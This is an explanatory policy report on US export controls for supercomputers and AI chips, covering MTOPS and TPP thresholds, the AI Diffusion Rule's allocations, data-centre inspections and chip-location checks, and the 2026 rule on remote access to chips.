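Chip and computer companies calculated the performance figures for their own products. Under APP at least, an official could usually repeat the calculation from public sales literature, because the formula used theoretical peaks and needed no test runs. Exporters even had to assume that a machine could do operations simultaneously if its manual or brochure listed that capability. A company would therefore have found it hard to understate its computer's speed to officials while advertising that speed to customers.

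The buyer's identity was harder to establish. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in about 50 countries of concern, known as tier 3. The threshold for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS, and the exporter decided which kind of buyer it had. In 1997 several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and one Chinese military buyer without a licence (GAO, *Export Controls*, 1999). Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce and other agencies then had ten days to object.

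Exporters submitted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead, found nine notices incomplete and required licence applications for the other 101. Commerce approved 16 of these applications, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Sometimes an exporter withdrew its application and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. Commerce had no system for identifying returned applications that exporters resubmitted, and relied on its licensing officers' memories.

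The notices were still useful, because nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received such computers without a licence, when exporters vetted customers on their own.

### Visits after delivery

The same law required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a tier 3 country on or after 18 November 1997. Each year the department had to tell Congress which computers it had checked and why it had not checked the rest, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1213*, an online copy of the provision with a summary.

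Either two-person teams flew out from the United States for two or three weeks at a time, or commercial officers from the local embassy made the visit. Their guidelines told them to note the serial number and any upgrades, confirm the machine's location, and look for signs of military or weapons work. They also had to ask whether anyone had remote access to the computer, and if so, who and why. GAO gives the results for the first year:

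| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Commerce had completed 104 visits, which was 27% of the total, or about half of those due outside China. It reported that all of them had gone well, meaning officials had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. In another case, still open at the time, it found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military user. So the visits could catch a diversion, but the law set no deadline for them.

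China accounted for most of the gap. It had allowed no visits to the 105 computers that arrived before an agreement in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later without a Chinese certificate naming the user, which the agreement called for but American rules didn't yet require. The agreement was weak. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee for GAO that China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries do the checking, and ruled out any check more than six months after a computer arrived. American officials could attend only by invitation. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

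Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO answered that Commerce had no analysis showing when that would happen. Commerce's concern was reasonable, though. Tier 3 countries had bought 279 such computers in the previous calendar year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report*, so the number due for a visit had risen by 40%. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor alone scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a duty to visit every machine above 2,000 would eventually have sent agents to inspect desktop computers. The current law avoids this by raising the threshold for visits along with the threshold for notices.

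Johnson said that even a completed visit confirmed only where a computer was, not what its owner did with it, which Energy Department officials thought was easy to conceal. Experts could have examined the data on the computer, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. The government relied mostly on exporters to monitor their customers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a later review of visits for all kinds of civilian goods with military uses, concluded that the visits gave only "limited assurance" of proper use.

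Some experts wanted to fit exported computers with devices that would report back to the United States. Officials told GAO that this would need the user's cooperation, that an unsupervised user could tamper with the device, and that it still couldn't distinguish between applications.

### Clusters built from machines below the limit

In the late 1990s, buyers increasingly had no need to import a supercomputer, because they could link ordinary computers with ordinary network equipment and download much of the software for free. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. That August the government raised the limit for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS, about 40% of what a buyer could already reach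 with parts that needed no licence.

GAO called the system "ineffective" for this reason. Clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers, according to Livermore. A facility in India advertised a supercomputer design built from clusters of workstations, even though the facility was on a US list of foreign organisations that might divert purchases to weapons programmes. The Congressional Research Service's later survey, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, defines high-performance computers to include clusters of ordinary machines, but the licensing rules rated each machine separately.

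The figure of 70,000 probably overstated the performance of clusters. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because this ignores the time a cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging results. Livermore thought clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand without a vendor's software. Some problems don't split into parts that separate machines can solve at the same time, so a limit on single machines could still have protected military work that depended on such problems.

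The State and Defense departments never fully agreed on how much clustering mattered. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. The Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone machine. Both may have been right, but about different computing jobs. AI training splits across many processors unusually well if the network is fast, so the State Department's view is more accurate for AI clusters.

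Officials and industry representatives thought tighter government controls on network equipment would be close to hopeless, because factories around the world made it cheaply. They thought some high-end equipment could still be controlled, because it was proprietary and buyers needed the vendor's support.

### Raising the limit

The government mostly raised the limit, doing so seven times between 1993 and January 2002, for a nearly thousandfold increase in total. The last six sets of limits for tier 3 were as follows.

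| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The argument for doing this was that once anyone can buy a faster machine elsewhere, a limit creates paperwork and costs American companies sales without keeping the computer from anybody. Livermore's analysts went further and suggested setting the limit at whatever level clusters could reach, which would have restricted the controls to computers they could actually keep from buyers.

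One of GAO's two main objections was that the government relied on manufacturers' forecasts instead of actual sales. In August 2000, for example, it chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001. The president justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making such a server. "Widely available" had no measurable definition, so nobody could show that a forecast had failed to meet it.

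GAO also objected that a computer's availability doesn't show how dangerous it is. The law required the president to assess the military uses of the computers that each threshold increase would decontrol, and GAO found that he hadn't properly done so. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The United States also raised its threshold alone in 2002, while the other Wassenaar members stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder to reach.

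I find GAO more convincing on the evidence than on the remedy.

Keeping the limit at 28,000 MTOPS would have required more and more licences for machines that buyers could partly replicate anyway by assembling their own. But the government used the limit to decide both what it could control and what was dangerous, and it only researched what it could control.

The Bureau explained that the 0.75 WT threshold, set with the switch to APP in 2006, took account of the Chinese clusters on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the agencies' records didn't show why they had picked that figure over others. Under that threshold, exporters would not have needed a licence for 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed since the 2002 increase. The Defense Department replied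 that computers last three to six years and that many of the 29 were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine the US government no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military.

The limit kept rising, to 29 WT and later to 70 WT, about 93 times the 2006 figure. Each increase was slow because many countries had to agree on it. The Wassenaar members agreed on one increase in December 2009, and the president's report on it reached Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The members agreed on the increase to 70 WT in December 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put it into American rules in 2023. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list still uses APP, with a limit of 24 WT for software used to develop or produce computers, and the entry lists six amendments between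 2009 and 2025.

### What carries over to AI clusters

The best feature of APP is that two people using the same published specifications should calculate the same number, because the formula specifies the bit length, which operations to count and whose performance figures to use. TPP inherited this approach, but the 2024 reporting proposal left out the bit length.

An AI rule also needs an explicit list of which connections make separate machines into one computer. The APP list would be useless for this because it exempts the networks that AI clusters run on. Any replacement will also become outdated, because a proprietary network can become an industry standard. Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department recommended reviewing any such measure every two years, which seems about right for AI chips too. Reviewers would need sales figures and a definition of "widely available"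 to avoid repeating the mistakes of 2002.

The methods for checking exports carry over less well to compute reporting. An export is a single event with a seller, a buyer, a border and a machine with a serial number, and officials can attach a licence to all of them. Inspections of AI chips abroad still depend on this. But the cloud provider in the example building can rent the same 20,000 H100s to one tenant in March and another in April without shipping anything, so an inspector could find every chip in the right rack and still not know who had used them.

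The inspectors of the 1990s asked about remote access, but it was one item on a checklist for a machine that usually belonged to its main user. At a cloud provider, every customer has remote access, so a proper answer would list every customer, when they used the chips, and how many they used.

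## Counting chips in data centres approved for export

The Bureau of Industry and Security asks some data centres abroad who their customers are and what they use. In October 2024 it opened the Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets exporters send AI chips to an approved operator without a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator keeps an inventory, reports twice a year and lets American officials inspect the site. Operators can apply from any country where the chips would otherwise need a licence, except China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau expected only ten applications, according to its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

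The Bureau asked far more of these foreign data centres than it had proposed three weeks earlier to ask of domestic cluster owners.

### What an approved operator has to show

An applicant lists its current and potential customers, describes its network, and states how much computing each intended use needs. It also describes its security arrangements and any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. Its national government has to assure the United States that the chips will be used safely.

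After approval, the operator reports by 15 July and 15 January each year. Each report includes, "as appropriate":

- the current inventory of controlled items the operator has received
- when the items arrived and who received them
- how the operator is using its computing power
- its current customers and how they use theirs

Officials can review the records behind these reports on site. An operator also agrees to visits to check whether it is meeting the conditions of its approval, which may include a limit on the computing power it provides to companies or countries of concern. A visit can therefore cover both whether the chips are there and who uses them.

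The reports still have gaps for someone checking a threshold. The list doesn't mention serial numbers, and "current inventory of eligible items received" could mean either everything that has arrived or everything that is still in the building. Officials see an explanation of the network when the operator applies, but the half-yearly report doesn't have to include an updated one. The operator must promptly report any material change. New cabling that joins two clusters into one ought to count as material, but the operator is the first to judge whether it does.

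### Allocations in TPP

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, expanded export controls by requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, kept the near-ban on arms-embargoed countries, and set limits for everyone else, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

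The smallest limit was a yearly exception. Any one owner could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence. An H100 scores 15,832, so:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = 1,699.1

An owner could receive 1,699 H100s, and the 1,700th would need a licence. The other limits convert in the same way.

| Limit | TPP | Whole H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exception, for each owner | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
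| Country allocation, total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,898 |
| Approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 39,982 |
| The same, second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 59,973 |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,880 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,858 |

The company allocations went to "National Validated End Users", companies that the Bureau had approved to run data centres in a particular country. These allocations were cumulative, so a company could have a total of about 320,000 H100s installed in a country by 2027, but could not add that many each quarter.

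All the company allocations are exact multiples of 15,825, which suggests that the Bureau began with round numbers of chips, such as 40,000 and 60,000, and gave each H100 that score, slightly below the data-sheet figure. With the data-sheet figure, the cloud provider's 60,000 H100s in the example building would exceed the limit for the second quarter of 2025 by 27 chips. An inspector would need to know which score to use before calling that a violation.

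A country's allocation didn't limit the total number of chips there, because once a company became an approved end user, its new chips counted against its own allocation instead of the country's. The Bureau also planned to publish a table of the total processing performance (TPP) it had licensed for each country, but a licence only permits a company to ship chips, and some might arrive late or never.

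Both kinds of allocation covered only installed chips, so chips that an owner had lost, broken, moved or resold no longer counted. This rule is sensible, but it makes proof of loss important. An owner that smuggled 1,000 chips to China and reported them destroyed could have imported 1,000 more under its allocation.

The yearly exception depended even more on the buyer's honesty. Because several exporters might supply one owner, the owner had to certify that its purchases from all of them stayed within the limit, and the exporter had to send that certificate to the Bureau within 30 days of the export. But the limit applied to each owner rather than each building, so thirty-six companies with up to 1,699 H100s each could have filled the cloud provider's suite without a licence. An official would have had to compare their addresses and ownership to notice that they might be one buyer.

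Companies based in the United States or the allied countries could instead apply to become "Universal Validated End Users", which could build data centres almost anywhere. They could put at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside that group of countries, and at most 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. To check these percentages, officials need the company's worldwide total, including chips in the United States that never needed an export licence. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in a single country outside the group, while one with 800,000 could put only 56,000 there. A company would therefore gain by overstating how many chips it owns, whereas under a reporting threshold it may want to understate the number.

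### What remains of the programme

Most of these limits never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it intended to rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (law firm Reed Smith, 2025). The rule's text remained in the regulations, and according to another law firm, Pillsbury, companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

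Part of the confusion arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved an older control into its new framework. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going elsewhere. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the Bureau confirmed in June 2026 that exporters still needed this licence.

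On 19 November 2026, the rule that introduced controls on remote access to chips also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. It kept an exception for companies that make or store chips. That exception requires exporters to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and to update those records at least every six months. Such records would also be useful for a shared data centre, but the exception doesn't cover training AI models.

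The 2024 approval programme came from a separate rule. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still described the programme's inventory logs and half-yearly reports as existing duties in September 2026. The programme probably survives in roughly its original form, without the allocations, but it is less clear how much of the Diffusion Rule's rewriting of it remains.

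### Who applies for a shared hall

For a data centre shared by several companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the chip owner the applicant, with written assurances from the other parties where necessary. The Diffusion Rule added that if a different company operated the chips, both companies needed approval. The Bureau presented all this as a clarification of the 2024 programme, so it is still the best guide to how officials would treat a shared site.

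Suppose the example building stands in a country where H100s need a licence. The cloud provider applies for its 60,000 chips and the neighbour for its 45,000. Each chip has one owner, so adding the two inventories gives the correct total of 105,000. The landlord doesn't apply, but both owners name it in their applications, and the Bureau could ask it for an assurance about the guards and locks.

However, the 2024 rule lets an approved operator use the chips only at its "own facility". The Bureau's older programme for India and China also allows a facility over which the company "demonstrates effective control", but the Bureau left those words out of the data-centre rule. The cloud provider rents its suite, so a strict official could decide that it doesn't qualify. The Bureau can't have meant to exclude all such companies, because its later explanation discusses sites where one party owns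 the data centre and another owns the chips, but it would have been better to cover those sites in the rule itself.

The tenant with 20,000 chips is harder to classify. If it sends jobs to machines that the cloud provider manages, it is a customer, and the provider lists it in the half-yearly report. If it rents whole servers for a year and runs them with its own staff, it might count as their operator and need its own approval. The Bureau's explanation doesn't say when a tenant becomes an operator. This matters because an approved operator is responsible for its own compliance instead of just being listed in the provider's report.

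If the two suites are approved separately, officials also receive two descriptions of the network, and a cable between the suites might appear in neither. The landlord could fill this gap by listing its cross-connects in a written assurance, which would be more useful than a general promise that the building is secure.

Under the Bureau's rules, an approved operator can move chips only to another of its own approved sites in the same country, so it would need separate permission to sell 1,000 H100s to another company in the same building. The landlord's staff might see the racks being moved, but the landlord has no duty to report it. An owner that had smuggled out some of its chips might also borrow its neighbour's for the day of an inspection. To guard against this, inspectors should visit both suites on the same day, but if only one owner has joined the programme, they may have permission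 to enter only that owner's suite.

### An inspection, step by step

Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe how inspectors from the Bureau or a private auditor could count the chips. Parts of their procedure already exist, while others, such as an online platform where companies would upload their records, are proposals.

At the start of an inspection, the company supplies its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. It also names the employees who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors can compare these documents with the Bureau's own records, but those show what exporters have shipped over the years, not what is in the building now. Approved data centres are easier to check than ordinary exporters, which don't have to keep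 inventory logs.

NVIDIA sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and many small resellers, so the trail can be long. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, but they rate this method as having low effectiveness on its own, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

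At the data centre, the inspectors count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the cloud provider's 60,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked 59 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% were missing, they would need to check 299 for the same chance. This works only if the inspectors choose the serial numbers themselves and the provider can't produce a convincing fake for each missing chip they choose.

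In export control, inspectors usually worry that chips on the list have left the building, so they pick serial numbers from the list and look for the matching chips. A company trying to stay below a reporting threshold would instead leave chips off the list. To catch that, an inspector has to pick racks on the floor and check whether the serial numbers of their chips are on the list. The inspector also has to see every room that might contain a rack.

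Next, the inspectors check that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on labels and stickers. Avellar and Grunewald note that someone could forge serial numbers. A stronger check is to verify the identity of a switched-on chip with a secret key stored inside it, but that takes longer, so they suggest screening the chips by serial number and confirming the result with the keys. Finally, the inspectors take photographs stamped with the time and place, save screenshots of the inventory system, and write a report on any discrepancies.

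### The replica servers

A 2026 American indictment shows why it matters whether the machines work. Prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the allegations, the scheme used replica servers that didn't work to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. The replicas were allegedly repackaged with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

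If the allegations are true, an inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test the equipment and to check the identity of everyone who meets them against the names the company sent in advance.

In a colocated building, the landlord's electricity meter would also help, because a replica that doesn't work draws no power. Past bills would be more useful than a meter reading taken during the visit, when the owner of the replicas could plug in heaters. None of this works for chips in a warehouse, where genuine servers are also switched off.

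### Checks from a distance

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of establishing where chips are. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, only during setup |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
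| Asking for random chips back | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Not invasive |

Fixed cameras would stream footage from the data centre over a secure connection. Each would hold a digital certificate to prove where its footage came from, and another camera would watch it for tampering. Nuclear inspectors use similar equipment, but cameras built to their standard aren't on general sale. In a video tour, an employee carries a camera while an auditor gives directions, perhaps asking to see a particular rack or to have someone hold up a code. Unexpected requests make it harder, but not impossible, to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video.

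Cameras are also awkward in a shared hall, where one pointed at the cloud provider's racks might film a neighbour's as well. They cover only the places where they are installed, so an owner could allow them in one cluster while hiding a second. Avellar and Grunewald point out that nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on checking particular facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

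An auditor could also ask an owner to send back particular chips, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where trained staff would check them. The deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small, since a study of 1,056 chips found that the operator already replaced about 0.45% of them each year. It would be more disruptive for a cloud provider, because removing one H100 usually means shutting down a server of eight, possibly in the middle of a customer's job. The Bureau would also need a central registry of serial numbers and owners to select the chips.

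Timing a chip's replies is the cheapest way to watch a large number of chips. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between message and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = speed of signal × time for the round trip ÷ 2

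Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that responds over fibre within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server that contacted it, since the signal has to travel both ways. According to Avellar and Grunewald, someone has already built a basic version of this location check for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

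The method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it can't detect theft in transit or from a warehouse. An owner can delay the replies, which makes a chip look further away and leaves the inspectors unsure where it is. A fast private line can make a chip look closer than it is if the estimate assumes ordinary internet delays. Someone who took over one of the trusted servers could invent the reply times.

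The high rating seems fair for telling whether a running chip is in Malaysia or China. But one millisecond of uncertainty in the round trip corresponds to about 100 kilometres of fibre, so the method can't distinguish the cloud provider's suite from its neighbour's, or from a warehouse across the city. A threshold inspector could use it to check that declared chips are roughly where the owner says they are, but it could miss undeclared chips, which might never receive a message.

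### The missing numbers at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is under investigation over possible smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list, and agents from the Bureau visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead on the criminal investigation.

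The two departments released the statement after news reports that the inquiry had stopped. Stanciuc (2026) relayed one of these reports, from the New York Times, in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) described a pause, and noted that as of 11 November no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA.

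The official statement doesn't disclose how many chips Megaspeed bought, how many the agents found, or whether the agents tested any. There may be good reasons to omit these details during a criminal investigation, but without them the statement can't show whether any of Megaspeed's chips were missing.

The investigators were at least right to ask the seller for its records before they visited the buyer, because those records could have given them a list that the buyer hadn't written. A useful inspection record would then show how many chips the seller supplied, how many the owner declared, how many the inspectors saw, and how many they tested.

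### Private auditors

The Bureau would struggle to do this at every large data centre. The administration requested $450 million for the Bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think it would still be short of resources. They describe its technology as outdated and look for methods that wouldn't require many more government staff. They would keep on-site inspections for high-risk exports and use cheaper checks to decide where to send inspectors. This sounds sensible given how far officials fell behind on visits to exported supercomputers.

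They also suggest letting private auditors do some of the work. The Bureau would accredit the auditors, who would check documents, inspect data centres and report what they found. No such system exists yet. Grunewald has co-written a separate proposal for one, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the case for it is fairly good. The number of auditors could grow with the number of chips, and companies that sell or own billions of dollars of hardware can afford inspections. Certification firms already trace goods through supply chains in other industries.

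The case for using an auditor is stronger in a shared building. Neither the cloud provider nor its neighbour would want to show its network plans to a competitor, but both could show them to the same auditor, who could compare them with the landlord's list of cables and tell the Bureau whether the suites formed one cluster.

The main argument against private auditors is that an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason not to look too closely. The companies under inspection would probably pay, directly or indirectly, and a strict auditor might lose customers to a lenient one. Private auditors also can't arrest anyone, and may not have intelligence on which sites to worry about. Unless the Bureau shared confidential shipping records with them, they would mostly be comparing the company's inventory with its own paperwork. A foreign government that dislikes visits from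 American officials may be no happier with auditors who report to those officials.

These objections mostly concern how the system is set up. If the owner could choose its auditor and see the report first, the system might add little beyond a more expensive form of self-reporting. It would be much more credible if the Bureau assigned the auditors, set their fees and sent its own staff to repeat a random share of the inspections. The Bureau would still need enough inspectors for the repeat inspections. Auditors could also examine how much computing a cloud provider has allotted to each customer, but they would need its billing and usage records.

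## The 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

For years, a company that couldn't legally buy American AI chips could rent them instead. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau also took the view that a company hadn't exported anything if it let foreigners run a program on its American server but not download it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that officials used a definition of "export" suited to physical shipments and machines on the customer's own premises.

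This left a gap in the chip controls. The 2023 licence requirement for supplying chips to Chinese-headquartered companies covered a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre abroad, an example the Bureau of Industry and Security gave. But if a cloud provider headquartered elsewhere bought the same chips and rented them all to a Chinese company, the requirement didn't apply, because the owner wasn't Chinese and the rental wasn't an export.

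In January 2026 the Bureau set licence terms for selling H200-class chips to China, including conditions on remote use. NVIDIA's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer checks, which establish who its customers are, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Pillsbury lists these checks alongside the physical security of the chips.

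The condition has no minimum quantity, so one unauthorised user on a single chip would breach it. To check compliance, an official needs to know who the remote users are but not how much computing each gets. To check compliance with the rule that followed in November 2026, an official needs to know both.

### What triggers the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and created section 744.24 of the export regulations. It is an "interim final rule", which means that it is already binding but the Bureau takes comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. A company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

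1. It exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. It has "knowledge" that the chips are for use in a data centre, in whatever country.
3. The data centre will provide direct or indirect access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
4. The computing is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

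More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. "Covered company" here means a company that meets the fourth condition.

Under the export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't escape the rule just by not asking what a data centre is for. The Bureau also requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly owns or controls them.

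The data centre's location doesn't affect the third and fourth conditions. A data centre in Norway needs a licence for its chips if it plans to rent enough of them to a Chinese company. Some early coverage suggested otherwise. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

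The rule controls chips based on how someone will use them, and still doesn't treat renting them out as an export. The control also applies after delivery, because the export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item never moves. If a data centre that has served only European companies starts renting above the limit to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips inside a foreign-made server, without the usual allowance for products with a small share of American content.

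Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The position seems to survive for chips rented out from inside the United States. The Bureau describes the new control as covering shipments to "overseas data centers", and chips that go from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Virginia are never exported. On that description, the Virginia data centre could still rent them to a Chinese company without this licence. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed and sent to the Senate, would instead bring remote access itself under export-control law.

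The rule imposes a licence requirement rather than a duty to report. The Bureau decides applications case by case, and a data centre below the limit doesn't have to apply. A data centre that is above the limit and ignores the rule doesn't apply either, so the Bureau can't tell the two apart by the lack of an application. The aggregate TPP on a licence application doesn't reveal much about customers, because it describes the shipment. An application for 60,000 H100s would list about 950 million TPP whether covered companies were going to rent all of the chips or none.

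### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A covered company could use up to 757 H100s without triggering the rule. Since H100s usually come in servers of eight, the practical limit is 94 servers, or 752 chips. If the Bureau used the slightly lower score of 15,825 that its 2025 allocations imply, the company could use up to 758 H100s. The rule also covers newer chips, many of which have higher scores, so fewer of those would trigger it.

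In the example building, 758 chips are 1.3% of the cloud provider's 60,000. The 2024 reporting proposal had a much higher threshold, 10^20 operations per second. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by the bit length gives the new limit in the same units:

- at 16 bits, 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so the 2024 threshold was about 133 times as large
- at 8 bits, 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, so the 2024 threshold was about 67 times as large

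The 2024 proposal's threshold would have counted all the hardware in a company's cluster, whoever used it, while the 2026 rule's threshold counts only the computing that covered companies receive. The cloud provider could therefore have 60,000 H100s and need no licence under this control if none of its customers were covered. A provider with 800 H100s would need one if it rented them all to a Chinese company.

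The Bureau says it set the limit at a level that "can be used for training or running" advanced models. That is clearly true of running them, but less so of training them. With 758 H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, a developer would take about ten months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations and more than eight years to reach the American one of 10^26. The limit is still defensible, because a developer can do a lot of fine-tuning and experimenting with fewer operations than either threshold, and a company that serves a finished model may never need to train one from scratch.

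A limit this low is hard to check from outside. At full power, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, which would be hidden by the normal variation in a 42-megawatt suite's power use. Counting the chips doesn't help either, because all 60,000 would be in their racks regardless of who was renting them.

### The same 800 chips under different arrangements

Suppose that covered companies rent 800 H100s, with a total score of 12,665,600. Whether their supplier is above the limit depends on the arrangement.

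| Arrangement | Above the limit? |
|---|---|
| One company rents all 800 in one data centre for a year | Yes |
| The same, but through a reseller | Yes, if the supplier knows |
| The same, but only to run an online shop's recommendations | Exempt |
| One company rents 400 at each of two sites | Only if the data centres are linked |
| Two unrelated companies rent 400 each in one data centre | Only if the Bureau adds them together |
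| One company rents all 800 for an hour | Only if brief access counts |
| One company reserves all 800 and never uses them | Only if unused access counts |
| One company rents 400 from each of two chip owners in one building | Only if the building is one data centre |

The Bureau's summary of the rule is fairly clear on the first three arrangements and on the principle behind the fourth, but it doesn't resolve the others. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

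Resale is the clearest of the shared arrangements in principle, because the rule counts indirect access. Suppose the tenant with 20,000 H100s is Japanese and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. A covered company now has access above the limit, but the cloud provider's records list only the Japanese tenant. The provider could require tenants by contract to disclose such deals, but it would depend on them to be honest.

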